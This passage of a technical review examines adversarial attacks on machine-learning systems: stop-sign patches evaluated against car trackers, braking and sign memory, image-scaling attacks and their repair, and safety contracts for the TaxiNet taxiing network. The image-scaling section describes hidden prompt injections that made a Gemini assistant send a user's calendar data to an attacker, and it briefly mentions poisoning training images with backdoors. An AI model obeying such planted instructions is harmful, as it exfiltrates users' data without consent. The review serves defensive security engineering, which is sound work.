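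Part of the explanation is how the 71.2 per cent was calculated. The detector in that pairing, YOLOv2, is old and cannot detect even a clean stop sign beyond 20 metres. Five of the nine ranges are beyond that distance, and all five count as nearly complete successes for the attacker. The same calculation for the clean sign, using the published detection rates, gives 66.4 per cent, so the pattern added only about five percentage points to what the detector missed anyway.

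### Trackers, brakes and the range that matters

The tracker and the brakes explain the rest. A tracker creates a track once the detector has reported an object in *H* consecutive frames, and deletes it after *R* consecutive frames without a report. In Apollo, Baidu's driving software, *H* is 4 and *R* is 6. In Autoware, an open-source system, they are 3 and 5, and one research tracker uses 4 and 40.

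Because the planning software works from tracks, an attacker has to prevent any run of *H* consecutive detections or, once a track exists, cause *R* consecutive misses. At 30 mph and 20 frames per second, the car moves 67 centimetres between frames, so it travels 4 metres during six missed frames and 27 metres during forty.

The brakes determine when the track has to exist. A car at speed *v* with deceleration *a* needs *v*²/2*a* to stop, which gives these distances without any reaction time:

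| Speed | Hard braking (6 m/s²) | Gentle braking (3.4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m |

A missed detection matters only while the car is close enough for the detector to detect a clean sign but still farther away than its braking distance. At greater distances, the detector would miss the sign even without an attack. If the car has no track of the sign by the time it reaches the braking distance, it cannot stop in time even if the detector recovers.

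Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the SIB attack on the detector YOLOv3 at 30 mph. Between 25 and 20 metres, the attack lowers the detection rate from 80 to 38 per cent. But between 20 and 15 metres, the last stretch before the car has to brake, the detector reports the sign in 90.4 per cent of frames. If frames are independent, the chance of four detections in a row among the roughly seven frames taken there is 86 per cent, without counting earlier frames. Once the track exists, the chance of six misses in a row at this detection rate is less than one in a million.

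The importance of the range also explains an exception Shen and colleagues had found. They tested three attacks in a simulator under 45 combinations of speed, weather and light. Two never made the car run the sign, and the third succeeded only at 10 mph. At that speed a car braking hard can stop in less than 2 metres, so the range that matters extends almost to the sign. The third attack worked best close up, where it hid the sign in more than 90 per cent of frames, and the car was moving slowly enough for the attack to hide the sign in enough frames that the tracker dropped it.

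The reassuring result of the main test also depends on how the test was set up. In a further test at 35 mph, Wang and colleagues varied the tracker's settings and the braking strength. The same FTE attack on YOLOv5 made the car run the sign in 18 per cent of runs on average, and in half of the runs that combined Autoware's tracker with gentle braking. It never succeeded with hard braking. A manufacturer that softens the braking for comfort can therefore make an attack on the detector dangerous, even if the detector itself stays the same.

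### Patterns designed for the whole car

The three attacks were originally designed to hide the sign equally at all distances. Wang and colleagues redesigned the patterns for the distances at which a miss affects the car, and accounted for how many frames the camera records at each distance. At those distances, the attacks' average success rate rose from about 31 to 69 per cent of frames.

The effect on the car was much larger. The team compared old and new patterns in the six combinations of detector and speed in which the car always stopped for a clean sign. The old patterns caused no violations, while the new ones caused violations in 10 to 100 per cent of runs, an average increase of about 70 percentage points. The failure of the old attacks therefore doesn't show that the car was safe, because they were designed to achieve the wrong goal.

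YOLOv5 gives the clearest example. At 35 mph, the car has to brake 20 metres from the sign. The new pattern hid the sign almost completely between 35 and 20 metres, so the car ran it every time. At 25 mph, the car can wait until it is 10 metres away. The same pattern hid the sign in only 4 per cent of frames between 15 and 10 metres, and the car always stopped. After another adjustment to the pattern, the car ran the sign in one run out of ten.

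Under attack, the simulated car was worse at avoiding pedestrians than at stopping at the stop line. It hit a pedestrian wearing the patterned T-shirt in 47 per cent of runs even before any redesign, and in 82 per cent afterwards. The claim that published attacks do not affect the car holds for stop signs in one configuration, but not in general.

All these figures come from a simulator. Shen and colleagues compared detections of an attacked stop sign in 20 real drives with those in their simulator, and found an average correlation of 0.75. That is decent agreement, but it covers only one attack and the detector's output, not the braking. Deleting detections at random also treats each frame as independent, whereas real misses tend to cluster, as SMIRK's did, and clustered misses are more likely than scattered ones to make the tracker delete a track. The runs are also few, and ten without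 a violation rule out only violation rates above 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. On the other hand, the attackers had full access to the detector, which few real attackers would have.

### Thirty tests on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested real cars on the roof of a car park instead of using a simulator. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from best-selling brands in the United States and have not revealed which is which. One car recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed limit signs, and one recognises both.

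The manufacturers' detectors are secret, so the team designed its patterns on two public detectors and hoped the patterns would transfer to the manufacturers' detectors. The team ran each of the 30 combinations of three attacks, two public detectors and five car-sign pairs three times.

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The two successful attacks hid the stop sign from the car that recognises both kinds of sign. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with the average of 51.6 per cent that the attacks' inventors had reported for transfer between detectors. The reported rates also did not predict which attacks would work. The two that succeeded had reported rates of 18.9 and 46.1 per cent, while the third, with 89.8 per cent, failed on every car.

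An attack counted as successful if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it. The team did not measure braking, so the results cover the complete sign recognition function, not just the detector, but they don't cover the behavior of the whole car.

With only three runs per combination, three successes show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the attack works at least 37 per cent of the time, and three failures show only that it works at most 63 per cent of the time. The researchers explain that even three runs per combination took more than two hours per car, and that the light would have changed during longer sessions.

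The low speed probably matters more. For safety, the cars drove at 5 mph and started about 50 metres from the sign, so the approach took 22 seconds. At 35 mph on a city street, it would take 3 seconds. The test cars had seven times as many frames in which to detect the sign, which made the sign harder to hide, so the 6.7 per cent may be too low for normal driving.

### A memory for signs

While looking for reasons for the many failures, the team showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited up to a minute and then drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. A tracker typically keeps an object for less than three seconds, but these cars store the sign with its position and delete it only after passing that position.

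The design makes sense for drivers, who need to know the speed limit long after the sign has left the camera's view. If one detection is enough to store a sign, an attacker can get a fake sign accepted by fooling the detector once, but hiding a real sign requires fooling it for as long as the car could detect the sign.

Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides the sign with 90 per cent probability each time has about a 35 per cent probability (0.9¹⁰) of hiding it all ten times. A fake sign that fools the detector only 10 per cent of the time has about a 65 per cent probability (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of fooling it at least once and getting into memory, so it is almost twice as likely to affect the car even though its success rate against the detector is nine times lower.

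Wang and colleagues turn this reasoning into two measures. They divide the approach, of length *d*, into *n* stretches and measure the attack's success rate *fᵢ* in each. The car drives at speed *v* and needs at least the time *t* to store a sign, so it has *d*/*vt* chances in total and *d*/*nvt* in each stretch. For hiding and for faking, the success rates are

SysHA = ∏ *fᵢ*^(*d*/*nvt*)

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − *fᵢ*)^(*d*/*nvt*).

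The table shows what the first formula does to the three hiding attacks. The "frame average" is the conventional measure.

| Attack | Known detector: frame average | Known detector: with memory | Unknown detector: frame average | Unknown detector: with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

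Oddly, two of the attacks do better with memory when the attacker does not know the detector. This is probably because the figures for unknown detectors are averages over six models, some of which may miss the sign for most of the car's approach.

Attacks that fake a sign benefit from memory. On a known detector, the frame average of SIB's fake stop sign is only about a third of the hiding attack's, but with memory the fake sign succeeds in 87.6 per cent of cases, against 45.1 per cent for hiding. On unknown detectors the figures are 64.2 and 12.4 per cent. With memory, refining a fake sign makes little difference. One design raised the frame average by 22 percentage points but the success rate with memory only from 98.2 to 100 per cent.

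The team tested no fake signs on the four cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports tests in which commercial cars drove past fake speed limit and "children crossing" signs, ten times for each scenario, with the memory empty before each run. The fake signs appeared on the display in 97 per cent of runs. This agrees with the prediction that faking a sign is easy, though the study used a different attack and doesn't isolate the contribution of memory.

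### How far to trust the formulas

Memory is a weaker explanation for the car park results than it first seems. All six attacks failed on the only car without memory, which does recognise stop signs, and the only car that any attack fooled has a memory for them. Wang and colleagues call memory only a potential major factor, and differences between the manufacturers' detectors may well matter more.

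The formulas also treat the chances at each moment as independent. On a single approach, the light, the print quality and the detector stay the same, so a pattern that works at one moment will probably work at the next. If all ten moments succeed or fail together, the chance of success in the example is 90 per cent for hiding and 10 per cent for faking, so hiding is the more likely to succeed, whereas faking is when the moments are independent. The car tests look fairly close to this extreme, because every combination succeeded in all three runs or in none.

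The storage time *t* also has a large effect. The experiments showed only that it is at most one second, and the published rates are averages over values from 0.05 seconds to 1 second. Over 30 metres at 30 mph, an attack with a 90 per cent chance of hiding the sign at each detection opportunity succeeds in 79 per cent of approaches if *t* is one second, but in less than 1 per cent if *t* is 0.05 seconds.

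Combining the formula with the braking distance reveals a third problem. In the SIB measurements on YOLOv3, the pattern hid the sign in at least 99 per cent of frames between 30 and 15 metres. Most of the detections that lower the pattern's rate to 45.1 per cent came within 15 metres of the sign. That is early enough for a dashboard display, but a car at 30 mph needs 15 metres to stop. A car that relied on this detector would probably run the sign on most approaches.

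That contradicts the 2023 simulation, in which the same detector recognised the SIB sign in 90.4 per cent of frames between 20 and 15 metres. The team used images from the attack's inventors in 2023 but recreated the attack itself for the later study. Two copies of one published attack can evidently lead to opposite conclusions about the car, so a manufacturer learns little from testing a single copy and seeing no effect.

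### Whole-vehicle tests since 2022

By early 2024, whole-vehicle tests were still rare. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) narrowed 9,748 search results to 21 papers in which researchers attacked a learned model in a running vehicle and reported how the vehicle failed. Eighteen concern cars and three concern drones, and most of the tests took place in simulators. The team found a lack of research on why some attacks on a model never affect the vehicle. The 21 papers cannot show why, because the team excluded papers that reported no vehicle failure.

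Newer work examines the parts after the model more closely. In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and drew a graph for each, showing when an error passes from one part to the next. According to their rules, a tracker can also help an attacker by turning an intermittent false detection into a continuous one. The software that predicts other vehicles' movements can then predict a collision with a nonexistent car at medium distance, causing the real car to brake hard.

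Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked three complete driving programs in the CARLA simulator without changing their code. Attacks that make the car stop often worked on more than one program. Attacks on the steering faced more obstacles. Two of the programs compare the model's planned path with the next GPS waypoint and steer towards the waypoint if the two are too far apart, so an attack that changes the planned path does not necessarily change where the car goes.

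Several studies from 2026 also let the car react to the attack. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the 2023 stop sign result as a central reason for testing on running hardware. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) tests patterned shirts worn by pedestrians, first on the detector and then on the simulated car. *AD²* (2026) measures how attacks affect a whole drive, though only on one simulated route of 1,130 metres. These studies suggest that specialists now take the problem seriously, but they do not give a percentage to compare with the 25.4 per cent of 2022.

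A whole-vehicle test can also be unrealistic. *RACF* (2026), which presents a framework for correcting a car's distance estimates, reports ten trials per setting with two stops each. It found that the attack's success depended mainly on how much of the sign the pattern covered, and it used patterns that cover 90 to 100 per cent of the sign. With that much coverage, a tester should check whether a blank sheet of paper has the same effect.

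### Requirements for each part

The two studies by Wang and colleagues make it possible to set fairly specific requirements for a car that has to stop at signs. The limits in the table are invented. The table assumes a speed of 35 mph, hard braking, 20 frames per second and Apollo's rule of four detections in a row.

| Part | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Four detections in a row of an attacked sign before the car is 20 m away, in 95 of 100 approaches | Filmed approaches to patterns that testers design for this detector and this range |
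| Tracker | No loss of a real sign in gaps of up to one second, and deletion of a false one before the car brakes for it | Replayed detection sequences with clusters of misses and of false reports |
| Memory | A stated number of detections before storage, and stated rules for replacement and deletion | Signs that appear briefly, disappear or contradict each other |
| Map or second sensor | A stop at every mapped stop sign, and stronger evidence for an unmapped one | Outdated maps, temporary signs and false GPS positions |
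| Whole car | A halt before the line, and no hard braking for fake signs | Complete approaches at every permitted speed and braking setting |

Like SMIRK's requirement, the detector's requirement is stated in terms of approaches, because the tracker depends on the order of the detections as well as their number. The camera takes 19 frames between 35 and 20 metres. If the detector has an independent 50 per cent chance of reporting the sign in each frame, it reports the sign in four consecutive frames in about 46 per cent of approaches. If it reports the sign in every second frame, it never produces four detections in a row. SMIRK's rule on five-frame sequences addresses the same problem but does not refer to the braking distance.

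A larger *R* lets the tracker bridge longer gaps between detections, but it also makes the tracker keep false signs for longer. Memory is the extreme case, because it works like a tracker that deletes nothing until the car has passed. A designer can make storage harder by requiring more detections. In the example with ten chances, requiring two detections instead of one lowers the success rate of the fake sign from 65 to 26 per cent but raises that of hiding a real sign from 35 to 74 per cent. With three detections, the rates are 7 and 93 per cent. The two rates always add up to 100 per cent because the detector reports a sign with the same 10 per cent probability at each chance in both attacks, and the same storage rule applies whether or not the sign is real.

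The rule can still depend on the sign. One detection may be enough for a stop sign, since an unnecessary stop is usually less dangerous than a missed one. A higher speed limit should require more detections. The rule also has to suit the car's speed. In *AdROD* (2026), a simulated car with a hardened detector begins to stop after three detections within a short time, two of them in a row. At high speed, one version of the defence had difficulty because the sign appeared in too few frames for the tracking that activates the defence.

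The requirement must also specify what happens when the car reads two different signs at the same place, for example because a sticker has turned one speed limit into another. The attack has to work from far away if the car keeps the first reading in memory, but close up if the last reading replaces it. Wang and colleagues raise this question but have not tested how commercial cars behave.

Only information from outside the camera can reduce both risks. If a map contains the stop sign, hiding the sign from the camera is pointless, and a sign that is not on the map is suspicious. The car park tests could not measure this benefit, because no map contains signs on a roof. In the public documents of 12 of the 13 brands with sign recognition, the researchers also found no evidence that the cars combine the camera with another source. Maps can also fail. A sign at roadworks is real but unmapped,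 and Shen and colleagues point out that attackers could target the channel for map updates. Wong and colleagues mention earlier work in which GPS-based rules caused driving errors without any attack.

A second sensor, such as a laser scanner, can confirm that a pedestrian or a signboard is there, but it is of little help in reading the sign. It can also be attacked. The 21 papers in the taxonomy include about as many attacks on vehicles that combine several kinds of sensor as on vehicles with one kind. In one attack, neither the camera nor the laser scanner detected a specially shaped traffic cone. Almost all the attacks on combined sensors required full knowledge of the model, so testers should give their attackers that knowledge. They should also let them attack both sensors together, because testing each sensor separately would not reveal an object that defeats both.

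## Image resizing as a weakness outside the model

An image-scaling attack exploits the software that shrinks each picture before it reaches the model, so it does not have to fool a detector as the stop sign attacks did. The attacker alters a photo of a sheep so slightly that people still see a sheep, but the shrunken copy shows a wolf. The model then classifies the copy as a wolf, which is correct for the picture it received. The model could pass every test run on it alone, including tests with evasion attacks, and the system would still be wrong.

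Almost every image system resizes its input. Many models accept only one size, often 224 × 224 pixels, while a phone photo may be 4,000 pixels wide. Resizing may be needed even with a fixed camera. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) mentions an NVIDIA driving model that takes 200 × 66 pixels, although the cameras NVIDIA recommends deliver at least 320 × 240. An attack on a car is still unlikely, because the attacker has to set individual pixels and can hardly do that through a lens. Services that accept image files from strangers are much more exposed.

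### Twelve pixels reduced to three

Suppose a program reduces a row of twelve pixels to three. All twelve have a brightness of 200, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and the attacker wants the result to be black.

The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one pixel from each group of four and ignores the others. If it copies pixels 3, 7 and 11 from a row of 12, an attacker can turn the result completely black by blackening only those three.

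Area scaling averages each group, so all twelve pixels affect the output. If the same three pixels are blackened, each output pixel is (200 + 200 + 0 + 200)/4 = 150, a somewhat darker grey. To get a black result, the attacker has to blacken the whole row, which anyone would notice.

Two numbers determine how many pixels count. The scaling ratio β is the original size divided by the new size, here 4. The kernel width σ is the number of neighbouring pixels that the method combines into one, here 1 for copying and 4 for averaging. For a picture that shrinks equally in both directions, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, show that the share *r* of pixels that count is limited by

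*r* ≤ (σ/β)².

Resizing by copying uses one pixel in 16 at a ratio of 4, and about one in 320 when a photo 4,000 pixels wide shrinks to 224. The attacker can raise the ratio by sending a larger picture.

### The discovery and the repair

Xiao and colleagues introduced the attack in 2019. It worked on the default resizing methods of Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, three popular frameworks for building models. Sample programs for these frameworks resized pictures automatically, so a developer could use a vulnerable method without choosing it.

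The team then attacked four commercial image-recognition services without knowing how they worked inside. About 150 test pictures were enough to find out a service's input size and resizing method. The researchers hid a picture of a sheep in each of 935 photos of other things. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every one as a sheep or goat, and Microsoft Azure tagged more than 60 per cent as "sheep" with over 90 per cent confidence. Three of the companies confirmed the problem and began working on a fix, and Microsoft discussed possible solutions with the team. A year later, according to TU Braunschweig (2020), nobody had reported a real attack.

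Quiring and colleagues looked for the cause in the source code of three widely used libraries. They found these kernel widths:

| Method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Area | β | β | β |

A fixed-width scaling window is dangerous because it stays small however large the picture is. When an image is shrunk by a factor of 4, "bilinear" scaling combines two pixels of a row for each output pixel in OpenCV and eight in Pillow.

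A successful attack must make the model mislabel the shrunken picture without being noticeable at full size. Quiring and colleagues showed attacked pictures to 36 people, who missed most of the attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow at scaling ratios above 5 but noticed every attack on Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods. The team also designed attacks for area scaling. These always produced the false label, but they overwrote so much of the photo that the hidden picture was visible every time. That damage makes them of little use to someone trying to get a violent photo past an upload filter.

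The researchers recommend area scaling, unless the averaging blurs details that the model needs. For developers who have to keep a vulnerable method, they propose a median filter. Before the picture shrinks, the filter replaces each pixel that the scaling method uses with the median of its neighbours. In the row of twelve pixels, the neighbours of a blackened pixel all have a brightness of 200, so the filter restores 200. An attacker has to change about half of the neighbours to defeat it. In the tests, the filter stopped all existing attacks and restored the original label in at least 99.6 per cent of cases. It took roughly a tenth as long to run as the model itself.

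Repairs this complete are rare in this field. This one was possible because resizing follows a short, fixed formula that people can analyse in full, and nobody can analyse a large neural network that way.

Training images go through the same resizing step. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (Quiring and Rieck, 2020) applies the method to training data, where it can hide a backdoor trigger from anyone who checks the images at full size.

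### Attacks on the resizing and the model together

The median filter works well against an attacker who wants to swap one picture for another. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2021) considered an attacker who hides only the small changes of an ordinary evasion attack.

Suppose such an attack has to change one pixel of the shrunken picture by 10. With area scaling at a ratio of 3, the attacker has to change all nine original pixels by 10. If the resizing uses only one of the nine, changing that one is enough. The total change, usually measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is then 10 instead of 30. Experiments on photos of faces match this calculation. Exploiting the resizing made the necessary change 3.0 times smaller at a ratio of 3 and 5.1 times smaller at a ratio of 5.

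The next table gives success rates on general photos. The attacker sees only the final label, can send up to 10,000 queries per photo, and must keep the total change below a fixed limit.

| What the attacker targets | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 33% |
| Model with resizing, using a standard attack | 36% |
| Model with resizing, using an attack that exploits the resizing | 74% |
| The same with a median filter, ignoring the filter | 19% |
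| The same with a median filter, allowing for the filter | 39% |

Testing the whole pipeline with a standard attack is therefore not enough, because the attack finds almost none of the extra weakness. The filter is even easier to misjudge, because a tester who ignores it measures an attack success rate of 19 per cent and concludes that the system is safer than the model alone, although a better attack succeeds in 39 per cent of cases.

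The filter fails here because an attacker can shift the median slightly with little effort. If five neighbouring pixels have brightnesses of 196, 198, 200, 202 and 204, their median is 200. An attacker has to blacken three of them to bring the median down to 0, but only has to raise the middle one by 2 to bring it up to 202.

Gao and colleagues conclude that four of the five defences they examined leave a weakness that attackers can use. One of the four, the median filter, still removes most of the attacker's advantage. With the filter in place, the attack succeeds in 67 per cent of cases after 20,000 queries, compared with 53 per cent for the model alone. The other three try to detect manipulated pictures, and they missed these changes because the changes were too small. Only the fifth defence, a filter that picks a random neighbouring pixel, withstood the attack. On average it has the same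 effect as area scaling, but in tests by Quiring and colleagues it lost up to 11 per cent of the correct labels on unaltered photos.

The joint attack also worked on Tencent's commercial service. Exploiting the resizing raised the success rate from 22 to 52 per cent with 3,000 queries per photo, which cost $1.18.

Separate tests would have missed all this. One team would have measured the model's resistance to evasion attacks, another would have confirmed that the filter stops image-scaling attacks, and both results would have been correct. Gao and colleagues advise developers to remove the weakness itself by choosing a resizing method that is robust by design. But area scaling removes only the attacker's extra advantage, and the model remains as vulnerable as it was on its own.

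Hooda's doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Robustness of Multi-Component Machine Learning Systems* (2025), makes the general argument that evaluation methods designed for a model in isolation fail once other components surround it. The thesis extends existing methods to account for those components and presents systems in which ordinary software compensates for a model's weaknesses. Eisenhofer (2023), in *Security of machine learning systems*, similarly objects that the usual threat models poorly describe what real attackers know, want and can do.

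### Instructions that appear after shrinking

When a language model accepts pictures, the hidden content can be an instruction. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, demonstrated prompt injections that become readable only when the software shrinks the picture. The injections worked on Google's Gemini command-line tool, the Gemini website and programming interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an assistant from another company.

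In the most serious demonstration, a user gave the command-line tool a harmless-looking picture. Resizing the picture revealed hidden text that made the assistant send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The attack also needed a second weakness, because the tool was connected to the automation service Zapier with a default configuration that approved every action without asking the user.

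Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking pictures. If they have to shrink a picture, they should show the user the version that goes to the model. Text in a picture should never trigger a sensitive action without the user's confirmation. The company advises against searching for the least vulnerable resizing method, which seems to contradict Quiring and colleagues. It reports no success rates in its post and doesn't say whether Google has changed its products.

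Later research partly supports the company's doubts. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) generated textured scenes, such as foliage or woven cloth, whose light and dark areas form words. They counted an attack as successful if a model could not report the words at 512 × 512 pixels but could after the picture was shrunk. Area scaling and a median filter each lowered the success rate only from 68 to 67 per cent. The words probably survive averaging because they are spread over large areas instead of a few decisive pixels. Area scaling repairs the flaw that Quiring and colleagues analysed, but it can't guarantee that a picture means the same at every size.

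Averaged over four commercial models, the new attack succeeded in 59 per cent of cases at 64 × 64 pixels, but only 18 per cent at 128 × 128 and 6 per cent at 336 × 336. The test of success depends on a model's output at full size, so a person might still spot the words. In a trial with two web-browsing assistants, the pictures led to a harmful action in about 4 per cent of cases, compared with about 2 per cent for baseline pictures.

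Zhao and colleagues also tested a detector that compares the full-size picture with nine smaller versions and rejects it if text appears only in the smaller ones. The detector reduced the attackers' success rate from 61 to 24 per cent. After the attackers adapted to it once, it still reduced their success rate from 43 to 15 per cent. It rejected none of the 70 harmless pictures in the main test, but a sample that small rules out only false-alarm rates above about 4 per cent, and a rate near that would be far too high for a busy service. The detector also has to examine ten versions of every picture.

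### Requirements on input preparation

The specification should require developers to resize images with area scaling or another method whose window grows with the scaling ratio. Testers can check this more thoroughly than they can check any property of a model, because the common methods calculate each output pixel as a fixed weighted sum of input pixels. A tester can light up one pixel in a black picture, shrink the picture and read off that pixel's weight. The specification could require that no pixel count for more than twice its equal share. At a ratio of 4, the equal share is 1/16, and nearest-neighbour scaling fails because it gives one pixel the full weight.

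The model then needs to be retested for accuracy on ordinary pictures, and perhaps retrained, because averaging makes pictures blurrier. A maximum upload size also helps, since it limits the ratio between the picture's original size and the model's input size. Refusing every picture that is not already the model's input size would be safer still, but Xiao and colleagues consider this unworkable for services whose users upload pictures of all sizes.

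Users should be able to see the exact copy the model receives. Vertex AI Studio showed them the original, and the command-line tool showed nothing. A preview doesn't help when an assistant collects pictures from websites by itself, so the system also needs limits on what the assistant may do.

Tests have to start from the original file and run through the same code as the finished product. A test set of pictures that are already 224 × 224 pixels skips resizing, the vulnerable step. Testers should know the resizing method, design their attacks for it, and also report results for the model alone. A gap like the one between 33 and 74 per cent then shows that the fault lies in the image preparation. The people who check the labels of training pictures should also look at the shrunken copies.

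A change of library must trigger a new test even if no setting changes. When a team trains a model with Pillow and then moves it to a product that uses OpenCV, the resizing method may still be set to "bilinear" and the output may still be 224 × 224 pixels, but most of the original pixels may no longer affect the result. Ordinary photos could look much the same, so an accuracy test might miss the difference. The specification should therefore name the library and its version, and someone must be responsible for repeating the weight test after every update. Phones need particular attention because Trail of Bits expects fixed picture sizes and poor resizing methods to be more common there. The same rule should apply to other conversions, because a Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), extends the problem to audio processing and to dithering,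 which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

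## What a camera network must guarantee to keep an aircraft on the taxiway

Engineers can analyse image resizing more completely than they can analyse a neural network that processes taxiway images. But the software that uses the network's outputs is ordinary program code, so engineers can calculate which wrong outputs it tolerates.

Researchers have tried setting robustness requirements for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a taxiway. The network uses a 360 × 200 pixel colour picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller turns these two numbers into a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and within 35 degrees of its direction.

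TaxiNet works in what engineers call a closed loop, because each of its reports affects the next picture it receives. A mistake moves the aircraft to a place where a second mistake may do more harm. By contrast, when a pedestrian detector misses someone in one frame, the next frame shows nearly the same scene.

### Assumptions and guarantees

A contract between components states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it must then guarantee about its outputs. To write one for TaxiNet, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, divide the system in two. One half, M₁, consists of the controller and the moving aircraft. The other, M₂, consists of the camera and the network. P is the safety property, that the aircraft stays within both limits, and A is an assumption about the network's reports.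 The rule has two premises and a conclusion:

1. M₁ satisfies P whenever the reports satisfy A.
2. M₂ always satisfies A.
3. Therefore the whole system satisfies P.

Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning and write the premises as ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, where "true" means nothing is assumed. Separate teams can work on the two premises, as long as both use the same A.

The choice of assumption A determines how hard each team's job is. If A requires every report to be correct, the first premise is easy to prove, but no real network will meet the second. If A allows any report, every network meets it, but the aircraft may leave the taxiway. The most useful choice is the weakest assumption, which rules out only reports that would make the aircraft break a limit.

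### Three steps to the edge

A small example illustrates such an assumption. An aircraft starts on the centreline. Each wrong report moves it one step outwards, and each right one moves it one step back, unless it is already on the centreline, where it stays. The aircraft is off the taxiway once it is three steps from the centreline.

| Reports (W = wrong, R = right) | Share wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
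| W R W R W R, and so on | 50% | Never more than one step out |
| W W W R R R | 50% | Off after the third report |
| W W R W W | 80% | Off after the fifth report |
| R 997 times, then W W W | 0.3% | Off after the last report |

In the third sequence, the aircraft's distances are 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3 steps, so it leaves the taxiway even though the network never makes three errors in a row. Banning three consecutive errors is therefore not enough. Limiting the error rate does not work either, because a network that is wrong half the time can be safe, while one that is wrong 3 times in 1,000 can be unsafe.

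The weakest assumption for this aircraft is that no unbroken stretch of reports contains three more wrong reports than right ones. We can also state this assumption for single reports by saying that the network must be right whenever the aircraft is two steps out. That version is easier to test, but the tester has to know where the aircraft really is.

A limit on the camera network's error rate is enough to keep the aircraft on the taxiway only if the errors are independent. If they are, the aircraft leaves the taxiway after an average of 1,020 reports at an error rate of 10 per cent, and after about a million at 1 per cent. The misses of the pedestrian detector in SMIRK came in clusters, and a patch of glare on a taxiway would probably cause clustered errors too.

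### Seven states for TaxiNet

Păsăreanu and colleagues wrote a program that generates the weakest assumption. They first simplified the system to three positions (left, centre and right, with borders 2.7 metres from the centreline) and three headings (left, straight and right, with borders at about 12 degrees), so the network can give nine reports. The controller has three commands, and three of the nine reports lead to each.

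The program starts from a model in which the network may report anything at any time. It marks the states in which the aircraft has broken a limit, works backwards to the reports that lead there, and forbids them. The resulting assumption about the network has 7 states, compared with 99 in the model of controller and aircraft. With 101 positions instead of three, the assumption has 301 states and the model has 92,709, and the calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

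The team also derived requirements on single reports, and these requirements depend on the aircraft's true state. The last column of the table combines them with the network's error probabilities from the team's code. Like the code, the column treats position and heading errors as independent.

| True position and heading | Commands that keep within the limits | Allowed reports, out of nine | Share of TaxiNet's reports that comply |
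|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | Any | 9 | 100% |
| Centre, heading left | Straight or right | 6 | 99.8% |
| Centre, heading right | Straight or left | 6 | 89.6% |
| Left, straight | Straight or right | 6 | 98.6% |
| Right, straight | Straight or left | 6 | 87.9% |
| Left, heading left | Right | 3 | 97.1% |
| Right, heading right | Left | 3 | 74.3% |

When the aircraft is on the centreline and heading straight, TaxiNet misjudges its heading in about a third of the pictures, but no single mistake of this kind breaks a limit. When the aircraft is on the right side and heading further right, about one report in four breaks a limit. Average accuracy does not show this difference. A developer who reads the table would collect more pictures from the right-hand side before trying to improve the result on the centreline.

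The requirements are also looser than the usual test, which counts every deviation from the truth as an error. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest training networks to meet these looser requirements, which might give better networks, but they have not tried it. Their industrial partner already uses the requirements to work out what to demand of the network.

### The assumption as a run-time monitor

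A run-time monitor is a small program that watches a component in operation. For TaxiNet, it sits between the network and the controller, tracks which of the seven states applies, and aborts if the assumption forbids the next report. The team checked a model of the complete system with the monitor and confirmed that the aircraft never breaks either limit.

Guaranteeing safety with a monitor leads to many aborts. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the probability of an abort approaches 100 per cent as the journey gets longer, though more slowly with a more accurate version of the network. The probabilities in their code give an abort probability of about 8 per cent after two reports and 49 per cent after ten. These figures do not predict how often a real aircraft would abort, because one step in the model moves the aircraft sideways by more than 5 metres, and a real aircraft would receive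 many reports over that distance. They do show that a monitor can guarantee safety around a poor network and leave the system almost useless. A separate requirement should specify what the aircraft does in an abort, since it can usually stop on a taxiway but should not stop on a runway it is crossing.

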